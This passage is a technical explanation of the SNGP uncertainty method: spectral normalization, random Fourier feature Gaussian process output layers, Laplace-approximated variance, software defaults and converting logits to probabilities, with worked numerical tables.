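The proof does not fully cover this example. It assumes that every input is either inside the domain or outside it, and shows that the best prediction is the model's own in the first case and uniform in the second. A weight of 0.6 means that the model cannot determine which case applies, so nature controls 40% of the probability. The formula is still optimal if the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities, because the uniform distribution is at the centre of the distributions nature could choose,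 but it is not optimal for the log loss, as the table shows. The last column assumes that the model is right about in-domain photographs and that nature makes the worst use of its 40%.

| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| The formula's mixture | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
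| Best possible | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.01 |

The mixture is much safer than the model's own prediction but barely safer than ignoring the photograph. In every version, the model should become less confident as the input becomes more likely to be out-of-domain.

The formula also takes $\pi$ as known. Liu and colleagues wrote that the result was meant to show that a good solution has to take the domain probability into account, not to supply a practical algorithm. The result does not show that SNGP, or any other method, estimates that probability well. The formula contains no distance, and the step from domain probability to distance is informal. A model could in principle estimate $\pi$ in some other way, for example from the density of the training data.

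The assumption of a hostile world is the most restrictive. In the 2022 journal version, Liu and colleagues added a footnote calling the uniform prediction conservative. It suits a case where the classes are very different and the true answer is as far as possible from the model's. Their example is a cancer model used on a patient who turns out to have a different cancer that needs a completely different treatment. But when a classifier trained to recognise trucks is shown a pickup truck, a prediction that favours "truck" is more sensible than a uniform one.

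The journal version is also more favorable to the ordinary softmax measure of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues consider distance from the decision boundary suitable for finding ambiguous test inputs when those inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They recommend distance from the training data for safety-critical uses where the inputs are likely to change.

### A difficulty in the definition

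Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x)\bigr), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and the average runs over the training domain. Their classic example is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

But an average over all the training data is a poor measure of a point's distance from the data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 3 in the plane, and the kernel has a length-scale of 1. The centre of the circle is 3 length-scales from every training input, yet by the formula it is the closest point in the plane to the data.

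| | Centre of the circle | A point on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance (2020 definition) | 9 | 18 |
| Mean distance (2022 definition) | 3 | 3.8 |
| Distance to the nearest training input | 3 | 0 |
| GP variance | above 0.999 | near 0 |

The variance at the centre stays above 0.999 however many training inputs lie on the circle, and its limit is $1 - 1/I_0(9)$, where $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function. No increasing function of the mean squared distance can be larger at the centre than on the circle, so the standard example of a distance-aware model fails the definition. The 2022 version dropped the square, but the mean distance is also smallest at the centre, so the example still fails. Distance to the nearest training input would at least rank the centre as more uncertain than the circle.

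The flaw is in the formula, and the GP behaves here as one would want. It is safer to read "distance aware" informally, to mean that uncertainty rises when an input leaves the regions the training data occupy.

Very far from all the data, the different notions of distance agree. Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if the hidden layers preserve distances, an SNGP's prediction approaches a uniform distribution as the distance from the training data goes to infinity, because the output layer returns to its prior. Valid images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, so the theorem does not determine how uncertain the model will be about a real photograph of something unfamiliar.

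### Keeping distances through the hidden layers

A GP output layer measures distance between features. For that to reflect distance between inputs, the hidden layers $h$ must keep distances within two bounds:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2.$$

Mathematicians call such a mapping bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound keeps tiny input changes, such as faint noise, from moving the features far.

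An arbitrary layer need not satisfy the lower bound, but Liu and colleagues noticed that a common design makes it easy to enforce. Many modern image and language networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input: $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. Suppose the correction never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$, so that $\lVert g_l(x)-g_l(x')\rVert \le \alpha\lVert x-x'\rVert$. The difference between the block's two outputs is then $x-x'$ plus a vector at most $\alpha$ times as long. At worst that vector points directly against $x-x'$ and shortens it to $1-\alpha$ of its length, or points along it and lengthens it to $1+\alpha$. Applying this to each of $L-1$ blocks in turn gives

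$$(1-\alpha)^{L-1}\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{L-1}\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The proof adapts a 2018 result by Peter Bartlett, Steven Evans and Philip Long. The strength of its guarantee depends heavily on $\alpha$. The table uses 12 blocks, as in the network that Liu and colleagues trained on two-dimensional toy problems.

| $\alpha$ | Smallest possible ratio of feature distance to input distance | Largest possible ratio |
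|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 ($10^{-12}$) | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the features are a slightly distorted copy of the input. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the lower bound is still positive, but two inputs could end up so close together that no kernel would separate them in practice. At $\alpha = 1$ the guarantee no longer holds, because a block with $g(x) = -x$ outputs zero for every input. These worst cases occur only if every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A trained network may preserve distances far better, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

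### Spectral normalization

In the simplest case the correction is $g_l(x) = a(W_l x + b_l)$, where $W_l$ is a weight matrix and $a$ is an activation function, such as ReLU, that never increases distances. The spectral norm of $W_l$ is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The factor $\alpha$ is at most this norm, so capping the norm also caps $\alpha$.

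Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates the largest one by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector. Each round multiplies the vector by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, and rescales the result to length 1, which turns the vector further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate, $\hat\lambda$, is the length of $W$ times the vector. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between the axes gives an estimate of 2.24. One round improves it to 2.98 and a second to 3.00. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. Weights change little from one step to the next, so an implementation can keep the vector and continue refining it.

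After each gradient update, the method compares the estimate with a chosen bound $c$:

$$W_l \leftarrow \begin{cases} c\,W_l/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c,\\ W_l & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $c = 0.95$ and an estimated spectral norm of 2.98, the example matrix is multiplied by $0.95/2.98$, or about a third. Its true spectral norm is then 0.955, slightly above the bound, because power iteration never overestimates the norm and here slightly underestimated it.

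Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), another single-pass method from 2020, controls distances differently, by penalizing the network when its gradient is above or below a target. Liu and colleagues argued that this penalty is poorly suited to residual networks because forcing the gradient of $x + g(x)$ towards 1 can push $g$ towards zero, leaving a block that copies its input. They chose spectral normalization because it is simple and changes the architecture and training very little.

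### The networks outside the guarantee

The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below 1. None of the image, genomics or language networks in the main experiments met the theorem's conditions. The ImageNet and genomics results come from the 2022 version.

| Task | Network | Bound $c$ | Why the theorem does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 6 | $c$ is above 1 |
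| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6 | $c$ is above 1 |
| Identifying bacteria from DNA | One convolutional and one dense hidden layer | 10 | $c$ is above 1 and there are no residual blocks |
| Sorting requests to a chatbot | BERT, a pre-trained language network | 0.95, on one layer only | Most layers are unconstrained |

A bound of 6 loosens the constraint considerably. Each residual block of the Wide ResNet contains two convolutions, so its correction could stretch a distance by a factor of up to 36, and a block like this can easily cancel its own input. The factor of 36 doesn't include the effect of batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs.

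The BERT experiment has a different problem. Liu and colleagues constrained only the pooler, a dense layer that turns the output of the last transformer block into a summary of the sentence. The pooler has no residual connection, so capping its largest singular value limits how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them, and shrinking causes feature collapse.

Liu and colleagues found that a small $c$ harmed accuracy in convolutional layers. They suspected that their method controls the true spectral norm of a convolution only imprecisely, and that batch normalization and dropout rescale layers in unexpected ways. The actual bound may therefore differ from the nominal one. For BERT, they found that pre-training, in which the network learns to fill in missing words, already produced features that preserve distances well, and that further constraints could harm accuracy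 and calibration. In their conclusion, they conceded that the need for a looser bound raises the question of whether there is "an alternative mechanism at play".

They advise trying values of $c$ such as 0.9, 1 and 2, and keeping the smallest that does not reduce the original network's accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, Liu and colleagues chose $c$ by the negative log-likelihood on validation data. Both procedures tune $c$ for performance on familiar data, and neither checks whether the hidden layers preserve distances between inputs.

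### Fewer dimensions, and low frequencies

The guarantee would have failed for the image networks even with a smaller $c$. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and in the 2020 experiments the Wide ResNet's features were reduced to 128 numbers before the kernel was applied.

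Smith and colleagues also describe how to find inputs that collapse. Around any image, a smooth network with fewer outputs than inputs has directions in which a small step leaves the features almost unchanged. Their method takes a small step in such a direction, recomputes the directions and steps again, keeping roughly the same heading. If the steps cover a fixed total distance $C$ and each has length $\varepsilon$, the features change by an amount proportional to $C\varepsilon$. Shorter steps can therefore make this change arbitrarily small, while the final image is still far from the first.

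This rules out a guarantee for all pairs of inputs. Distances between natural images may still be preserved, since such images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Liu and colleagues had noted in 2020 that distances can be approximately preserved even after a large reduction in dimension.

To explain why the constraint might still work, Smith and colleagues looked at what image networks lose when they shrink an image. A layer that halves the resolution does the same thing as an ordinary layer whose output then has every second row and column discarded. If the network smooths the image first, shrinking it removes fine detail but leaves coarse structure intact. They proved that a residual block with $\alpha$ below 1 keeps a lower bound on the distance between blurred versions of two images, provided the images differ mostly in coarse structure. A network that halves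 the resolution twice would then preserve differences in patterns up to a quarter of the highest frequency the original image can hold.

An image of one-pixel stripes and the same image shifted by one pixel differ only in fine detail, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network preserves the difference. Smoothing and shrinking turn both plain grey. Confusing the two is harmless because they look alike to a person, but the network also can no longer tell either from a blank image.

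The frequency account requires the difference to stay mostly coarse at every layer before a reduction in resolution, and it still requires $\alpha$ below 1. Smith and colleagues could not prove the first condition and thought it unprovable without further assumptions. In their experiments, the broader conclusions appeared to hold when they relaxed some of these conditions to match the networks in use, so the evidence for the settings used in practice is empirical.

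### The case for approximate preservation

By 2022 Liu and colleagues had changed their claim. They restricted the theorem to inputs and features of the same dimension, cited Smith and colleagues' objection, and described SNGP's hidden layers as "approximately" distance-preserving. They called strict distance preservation impossible and probably undesirable.

The second half of that judgement is persuasive. A very small $c$ pushes every block towards copying its input, and a network that changes its input very little cannot learn much. Preserving pixel distances would also preserve distances that do not matter. The two striped images are 32 units apart in pixels, so a 12-block network with $\alpha = 0.1$ would have to keep their features at least 9 units apart, although the images look the same and a useful classifier should bring them together.

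Ordinary training stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the classes and does little to preserve the others. Liu and colleagues limit this stretching by capping the weights. They describe the aim as a balance in which the network can still discard some information but is less able to discard nearly everything unrelated to the labels.

They also argued that bounds on surface distance, such as distance in pixels, carry over to distance in meaning. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the distance in meaning to the surface distance for a pair of inputs. If the surface bounds are $L_1$ and $L_2$, the bounds on meaning are $L_1/\rho$ and $L_2/\rho$. This is correct, but the lower bound is weak where it matters most. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small edit that can reverse its meaning, so $\rho$ is large and the lower bound is close to zero. The two sentences could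 have almost the same features and still satisfy the bound.

Data augmentation and pre-training can train a network to recognize which differences matter, and Liu and colleagues expect them to preserve meaningful distances better near the data they cover. Spectral normalization needs no outside data or knowledge of the task, and they say it provides a looser guarantee over the whole input space. That guarantee no longer holds at $c = 6$, where spectral normalization is a form of regularization with a plausible rationale, and the case for it depends on whether it improves the results.

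## 2020: the Gaussian process output layer, step by step

SNGP needs an output layer that behaves like a GP on the features but avoids the $N \times N$ matrix in the exact formulas. Liu and colleagues combined two established tools, random Fourier features and the Laplace approximation, because the resulting layer fits into an ordinary training program with few changes. They were not trying to improve on the accuracy of existing approximations.

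### Random cosines in place of the kernel

The layer receives a feature vector $h$ with $d$ entries and computes $D$ new numbers from it, usually 1,024:

$$\varphi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b)$$

The cosine acts on each entry separately. The entries of the $D \times d$ matrix $W$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the $D$ phases in $b$ are uniform draws between 0 and $2\pi$. $W$ and $b$ stay fixed during training. Each row of $W$, together with its phase, defines one wave across feature space.

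Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced these random Fourier features in 2007. Their useful property is that the inner product $\varphi(h)^\top\varphi(h')$ approximates the RBF kernel. To see why, take one row $w$ and its phase $b$, and multiply the wave's values at two points:

$$2\cos(w^\top h+b)\cos(w^\top h'+b) = \cos\bigl(w^\top(h-h')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(w^\top(h+h')+2b\bigr)$$

The second term averages to zero over the random phase. In the first term, $w^\top(h-h')$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance $\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$, and the average cosine of such a variable is $e^{-\text{variance}/2}$. The whole expression therefore averages to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h-h'\rVert^2)$, which is the kernel. The inner product is the mean of $D$ such expressions, so it approaches the kernel as $D$ grows.

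Suppose there is one feature and the two points are $h=0$ and $h'=1$, so the kernel between them is 0.61. Four random waves might look like this.

| Weight $w$ | Phase $b$ | Cosine at 0 | Cosine at 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| −1.2 | 4.0 | −0.65 | −0.94 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | −0.80 | −0.94 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The products sum to 1.65, and multiplying by $2/D = 0.5$ gives 0.83. That is a poor estimate of 0.61, but an error of this size is normal with four waves. With 1,024 waves the typical error at this distance is below 0.03.

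For two distant points, each expression has mean 0 and variance 1, so the typical error of the inner product is $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.03 at $D = 1024$. The true kernel drops below 0.03 at a distance of about 2.6. Beyond that distance, the inner product can be used to tell that two points are far apart, but not to estimate the distance between them.

Liu and colleagues compared this approximation with an exact GP on a regression problem with one input dimension. Like the exact GP, the approximation had low variance near the training points, high variance elsewhere and a mean that returned towards zero. It also had periodic ripples, which come from the cosines. They used the RBF kernel for simplicity and noted that a different activation function or distribution for $W$ would give other kernels.

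### Training the output weights

With two classes there is one logit, $g = \varphi(h)^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ is a vector of $D$ trainable weights. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/r$. The logits at any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between the logits for $h$ and $h'$ is $\varphi(h)^\top\varphi(h')/r$, which is approximately the RBF kernel divided by $r$. The layer is therefore an approximate GP with only $D$ unknowns.

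Here $r$ always means the ridge. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues use a single symbol, $\tau$, for the prior variance in some formulas and for the ridge in others. The two are reciprocals, so the formulas agree only when both equal 1.

Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac{r}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, which comes from the prior. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts $\beta$ and all the hidden layers together. For optimization, the GP layer is a frozen hidden layer with a cosine activation, followed by a normal linear layer. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues set the penalty to zero, which they found sufficient in most cases. The prior then affects only the variance, not the logits.

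### From curvature to variance

Training finds one good value of $\beta$. The variance depends on how much $\beta$ could change while still fitting the data about as well. The exact posterior for $\beta$ has no simple form because the labels are classes, so Liu and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at its peak. The Gaussian's precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak, so a more sharply curved peak gives a smaller variance.

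Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ be the predicted probability of class 1. The loss is $-\log p$ if the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is 0. In both cases its second derivative with respect to $g$ is $p(1-p)$. Since $g = \varphi^\top\beta$, each training example adds $p(1-p)\,\varphi\varphi^\top$ to the precision matrix, and the prior adds the ridge:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = rI + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top, \qquad \text{variance}(x) = \varphi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\varphi(x)$$

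If the ridge is 1 and 100 training examples share one feature vector $\varphi$ of length 1, the precision in that direction is $1+100\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network predicts for all of them. The variance of the logit there is the reciprocal of the precision. It is 1/25, or 0.04, when $p = 0.6$, and 1/1.99, or about 0.50, when $p = 0.99$. An input whose $\varphi$ is perpendicular to the shared vector keeps the prior variance of 1 in both cases.

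Confident predictions reduce the variance less because they leave a wider range of logits compatible with the labels. At $p = 0.6$, about 60 of the 100 labels should be 1. Raising the logit by one would increase that to about 80, a difference large enough to detect with 100 labels. At $p = 0.99$, the same change would raise the expected number only from 99 to 99.6, and 100 labels are too few to reliably distinguish the two.

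This is correct for estimating a logit but awkward for measuring distance. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly is confident at nearly every training point, so the variance there may hardly fall. The effect depends strongly on the ridge $r$. For the 100 shared examples, the variance is $r/(r+100\,p(1-p))$ times its value far from the data.

| Prediction $p$ | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Fraction of far-away variance, ridge 1 | Fraction of far-away variance, ridge 0.001 |
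|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

With a ridge of 1 and predicted probabilities of 0.999, a location with 100 training examples has almost as much variance as one with none. With a ridge of 0.001, it has only a hundredth as much. Both settings are in use, so descriptions of the ridge, which usually present it as a number that keeps the matrix invertible, should also mention its effect on the variance.

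### The algorithm and its cost

The complete training procedure is as follows.

1. Draw $W$ and $b$ at random and freeze them.
2. For each batch, take a gradient step on the hidden layers and $\beta$, then apply spectral normalization to the hidden layers.
3. During the last pass through the data, start the precision matrix at $rI$ and add $p(1-p)\,\varphi\varphi^\top$ for every example.
4. Invert the precision matrix once to get $\Sigma$.

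To make a prediction, the model does the following.

1. Compute the features $h(x)$ with one pass through the network, and then $\varphi(x)$.
2. Compute the logit $\varphi(x)^\top\beta$.
3. Compute the variance $\varphi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(x)$.
4. Combine the logit and the variance into a probability, which the next section covers.

In principle, step 3 of training should hold the hidden layers fixed, because the precision matrix is supposed to describe a single set of features. Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train these layers made no significant difference, probably because the features have nearly stopped changing by then.

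The precision matrix has $D^2$ entries, about a million for $D = 1024$, compared with 2.5 billion in the exact kernel matrix for CIFAR-10. Adding one example takes about a million multiplications, so a pass through the 50,000 training images takes about 50 billion. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $D^3$, or one billion, multiplications and happens once. The computation required for training therefore grows linearly with the number of examples.

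At prediction time, computing the variance takes about a million multiplications per input. The product $Wh$ takes another 131,000 if there are 128 features, and each logit takes 1,024.

### More than two classes

With $C$ classes, each class $k$ has its own weight vector $\beta_k$, and all the classes share the same $\varphi$. The second derivatives now form a matrix with $CD$ rows and columns, made up of $D \times D$ blocks:

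$$H_{kk} = rI + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top, \qquad H_{kk'} = -\sum_i p_{ik}\,p_{ik'}\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top \quad (k\neq k')$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and $D = 1024$, the full matrix has about $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes in single precision. Liu and colleagues therefore drop the blocks that link different classes and invert each $H_{kk}$ separately, which gives each class its own covariance $\Sigma_k$.

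Dropping those blocks can understate the uncertainty about each logit and overstate the uncertainty that affects the prediction. Suppose there are two classes with a softmax, a ridge of 1 and the same 100 shared examples with predictions of 0.99 and 0.01. The full matrix gives each logit a variance of 0.67, and separate inversion gives 0.50. The softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The full matrix gives that difference a variance of 0.67, while treating the two logits as independent gives 1.01.

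A thousand separate matrices would still take up 4 gigabytes. For tasks with many classes, Liu and colleagues use one shared matrix, weighting each example by its highest class probability $p_i^*$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = rI + \sum_i p_i^*(1-p_i^*)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$$

They call the resulting covariance an upper bound on the per-class covariances, but it is a lower bound. The function $p(1-p)$ is symmetric around 0.5 and increases up to that point. For any class $k$ other than the top one, $p_k$ is no larger than $p^*$ and no larger than $1-p^*$. It is therefore no larger than the smaller of the two, which is at most 0.5, so

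$$p_k(1-p_k) \le p^*(1-p^*).$$

Every example then adds at least as much to the shared precision matrix as to any class's own matrix. A larger precision means a smaller variance, so the shared variance is never larger than any class's own variance.

Suppose again that 100 examples share a unit-length $\varphi$, the ridge is 1, and the network gives each example probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes. The per-class variances are 0.040, 0.045 and 0.10, and the shared variance is 0.040. The gap can be much wider with many classes. If the top probability is still 0.6 but another class has a probability of 0.0001 on all 100 examples, that class has a variance of 0.99, close to the prior, while the shared variance is still 0.040.

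The shared variance is therefore a poor choice for anyone who needs a cautious estimate, because it is the least cautious one available. This matters less for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where only the ranking counts and one number per input is convenient. Liu and colleagues used the shared matrix for CIFAR-100, the 150-class chatbot task and ImageNet. The layer in TensorFlow's tutorial also returns one variance per input for all classes.

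### The same layer in kernel form

The formulas so far contain no distances. To bring them out, Liu and colleagues consider a squared loss with numerical targets $y$, so that every example has a weight of 1. A standard piece of matrix algebra, the Woodbury identity, then turns the $D \times D$ formulas into $N \times N$ ones:

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top(K+rI)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{r}\left[k(x,x) - k_*^\top(K+rI)^{-1}k_*\right]$$

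Here $K$ and $k_*$ contain inner products of the random features, which approximate the RBF kernel. These are the exact GP formulas with the ridge $r$ in place of the noise variance, except that the variance is multiplied by $1/r$. For the one-point example in the background section, a ridge of 0.1 gives variances ten times those in the table: 0.9 at the training point, 6.7 at distance 1 and nearly 10 far away.

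For classification, the term $r$ for each training example becomes $r/(p_i(1-p_i))$. Each example then acts like a measurement whose noise depends on the model's confidence. With a ridge of 1, the noise variance is 4.2 for a prediction of 0.6 and 101 for a prediction of 0.99. The logit also has a simple form if training includes the penalty and reaches its minimum:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,k(x,x_i)$$

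Both the logit and the variance therefore depend on a test input through its kernel values with the training examples. These values fall towards zero as the input's features move away from those of every training example. The logit then goes to zero, which gives a probability of 0.5 when there are two classes, and the variance rises to its maximum of about $1/r$.

That limit is exact for a true RBF kernel but only approximate for random features. A finite sum of cosines does not decay to zero with distance, so the inner products keep fluctuating by about 0.03. In principle, nearly all the cosines could line up again with a training example at some very distant point, and the model would treat that point as similar to the training data. With 1,024 cosines, this is too rare to matter in practice.

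The limited number of waves matters more if the training data are very varied. Averaged over widely spread inputs, $\varphi\varphi^\top$ is $I/D$, so the average far-away variance, as a fraction of the prior variance, is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{r}{r+\lambda_j},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the sum over training examples in the precision matrix. This is roughly the share of the $D$ directions that the training data leave undetermined. If the features of ten classes contract to ten distant points, the data determine only ten of the 1,024 directions, and the average is 0.99 or more. A thousand such points would determine 1,000 directions, and with enough data the average could fall as low as 24/1,024, or 0.02. Unfamiliar inputs would still have more variance than familiar ones, but the contrast would be smaller than with an exact GP.

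Real features do not contract as neatly as in this calculation, and Liu and colleagues found that performance was fairly insensitive to $D$. They recommend values between 512 and 2,048. Still, the calculation is a reason to try more random features on tasks with many classes.

### What "asymptotically exact" covers

Liu and colleagues describe the Laplace approximation as asymptotically exact, based on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. By this theorem, under suitable conditions, the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian as the data grow. The theorem can apply here because, with $h$, $W$ and $b$ held fixed, the only parameters are the output weights, and their number does not grow with the dataset.

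The theorem does not cover the other approximations. The error from using 1,024 cosines does not change with the number of training examples. The theorem also does not account for uncertainty in the hidden layers, which SNGP treats as known even though it learned them from the same data. It applies to the full matrix of second derivatives, not to the per-class or shared versions.

The conditions can also fail in practice. If the hidden layers separate the training classes perfectly and there is no penalty on $\beta$, the loss has no minimum. The logits can then grow without limit, which shrinks each example's weight $p(1-p)$ towards zero. The theorem requires information to accumulate as data is added, which may not happen in this case.

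### Accumulating the precision matrix in practice

The simplest way to build the precision matrix is the exact sum in step 3. A program that adds to the matrix during every pass, instead of only the last, must reset it at the start of each pass. TensorFlow's tutorial does this with a short callback. Without the reset, the tutorial's 100 passes would count every example 100 times, mostly with outdated features. In the shared-vector example with predictions of 0.99, the variance would fall from 0.50 to 0.01.

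The sum also needs a positive ridge if there are fewer examples than random features. The tutorial has 1,000 training points and a default of 1,024 random features, so its matrix would have no inverse without the ridge. In 2020 Liu and colleagues described a version of the exact sum that starts from zero, which is safe only if the training data cover all $D$ directions.

The alternative is a moving average over batches:

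$$\Sigma^{-1} \leftarrow m\,\Sigma^{-1} + (1-m)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}} p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$$

Liu and colleagues set $m$ to 0.999, but in the main text of the 2020 paper, $m$ is the small weight on the new batch. The moving average suits endless streams of data, which have no last pass. In 2022 they used the exact sum for CIFAR and the genomics task, and the moving average for larger tasks such as ImageNet.

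The two methods give different matrices. The moving average settles near the average contribution of one batch, although Liu and colleagues write that it converges to the ridge plus the sum over the whole dataset. With batches of 100 from 50,000 examples, one batch contributes on average 1/500 of the full sum, so the variances are about 500 times larger.

The update also multiplies the ridge by $m$ at every step. After 1,000 steps 37% of it remains, and after 10,000 steps only 0.005%. A direction in which no training example has a component then has almost no precision and therefore a very large variance. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the moving average against the exact matrix in small experiments before relying on it, which is sensible given these differences.

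### Length-scale and normalization

The layer divides the features by the length-scale $\ell$ before they reach the random waves, which is equivalent to drawing the entries of $W$ with a standard deviation of $1/\ell$. Liu and colleagues use $\ell = 2$ and report that performance is not very sensitive to this choice. The length-scale matters a great deal in an ordinary GP, but here the hidden layers train along with the output layer and can spread the features out or pull them together to suit the kernel.

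Layer normalization is an optional step that shifts and rescales each input's features to have mean 0 and variance 1. Every feature vector then has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the distance between two vectors depends only on their angle. With 128 features and $\ell = 2$, the kernel falls to 0.5 at an angle of 12 degrees and to about $10^{-14}$ at a right angle, so almost everything outside a narrow cone around a training example counts as completely unfamiliar.

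Normalization also discards the overall size of the features. If an input's features are exactly five times those of a training example, normalization makes the two identical, and the GP gives them the same variance. Pearce and colleagues had found that unrelated images tend to produce unusually small features, and normalization removes that signal. Liu and colleagues always used layer normalization in 2020, though they later found that performance was not sensitive to it.

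### Software defaults

Google released the layer in its Edward2 library, and several other packages now include a version of it. One is Fortuna, an uncertainty library from Amazon Web Services, which documents its version in *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP)*. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present *probly*, a Python package that adds uncertainty methods to existing models. According to their comparison of packages, lightning-uq-box and untangle also include SNGP, but torch-uncertainty does not.

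| Setting | Liu and colleagues | AWS Fortuna | Hofman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 1,024 (2,048 for BERT) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Length-scale | 2 | 1 at first, then trained | 1 on CIFAR-10, 20 on ImageNet |
| Ridge | 0.001 with the moving average | 1 | 1 |

Fortuna uses the exact sum by default, resets it at each pass and leaves layer normalization off. The example layer in TensorFlow's tutorial uses the same three settings. Its setting for the number of random features is named "num_inducing", although the layer has no inducing points.

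Hofman and colleagues set the length-scale indirectly, through the standard deviation of $W$. They use 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. This twentyfold difference suggests that the length-scale needs to be chosen more carefully than the reported insensitivity implies, at least when it is far from a suitable value.

Fortuna's layer differs from the published method in a way that its list of settings does not show. In AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.model.utils.random_features*, which its developers adapted from Edward2, every training example has a weight of 1 instead of $p(1-p)$. This is the formula for regression with a squared loss, so for a classifier it is no longer a Laplace approximation, but it avoids the problem with confident examples. With a ridge of 1, a hundred examples that share a unit-length $\varphi$ reduce the variance to about 0.01, whether the network's predictions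 are 0.6 or 0.999. This is arguably the better choice for measuring distance from the training data.

The code also omits the factor $\sqrt{2/D}$ by default, because the factor would change the effective learning rate of the hidden layers. With 1,024 random features, the squared length of $\varphi$ is then about 512 instead of 1. Fortuna multiplies the variance by the ridge, which cancels the $1/r$ in the kernel form, so the variance far from the training data is about 512 for any ridge. The published formulas give about 1 with a ridge of 1 and about 1,000 with a ridge of 0.001. A variance of 5 could therefore indicate a familiar input under one set of defaults and be impossible under another, so a threshold chosen for one implementation does not carry over to another.

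## 2020 to 2022: from logits and variance to probabilities

For each input, SNGP's output layer produces a mean and a variance for every logit. Applying the softmax to the means alone would ignore the variance. Suppose a two-class model has a mean logit of 3, but the true logit is equally likely to be 0 or 6. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, while logits of 0 and 6 give 0.50 and 0.998. The model should report the average of the last two, 0.75, because it accounts for both possible logits.

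When the logits $g$ follow a Gaussian distribution with means $m$ and covariance $V$, the average becomes an integral:

$$p_k = \int \text{softmax}_k(g)\;\mathcal{N}(g;\,m,\,V)\,dg$$

This integral has no closed form. SNGP can estimate it by random sampling or approximate it with a formula.

### Sampling in the last layer

In 2020 Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of logits from the Gaussian for each input, applied the softmax to each set and averaged the results. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, this needs only one pass through the network, because that pass gives the mean and variance used to draw all ten sets. The random noise must differ between classes, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

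The sampling adds little computation on a large network. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, found that drawing a thousand samples on ResNet-50 added an overhead of about 7% of a forward pass. The relative overhead is larger for the small models in embedded systems.

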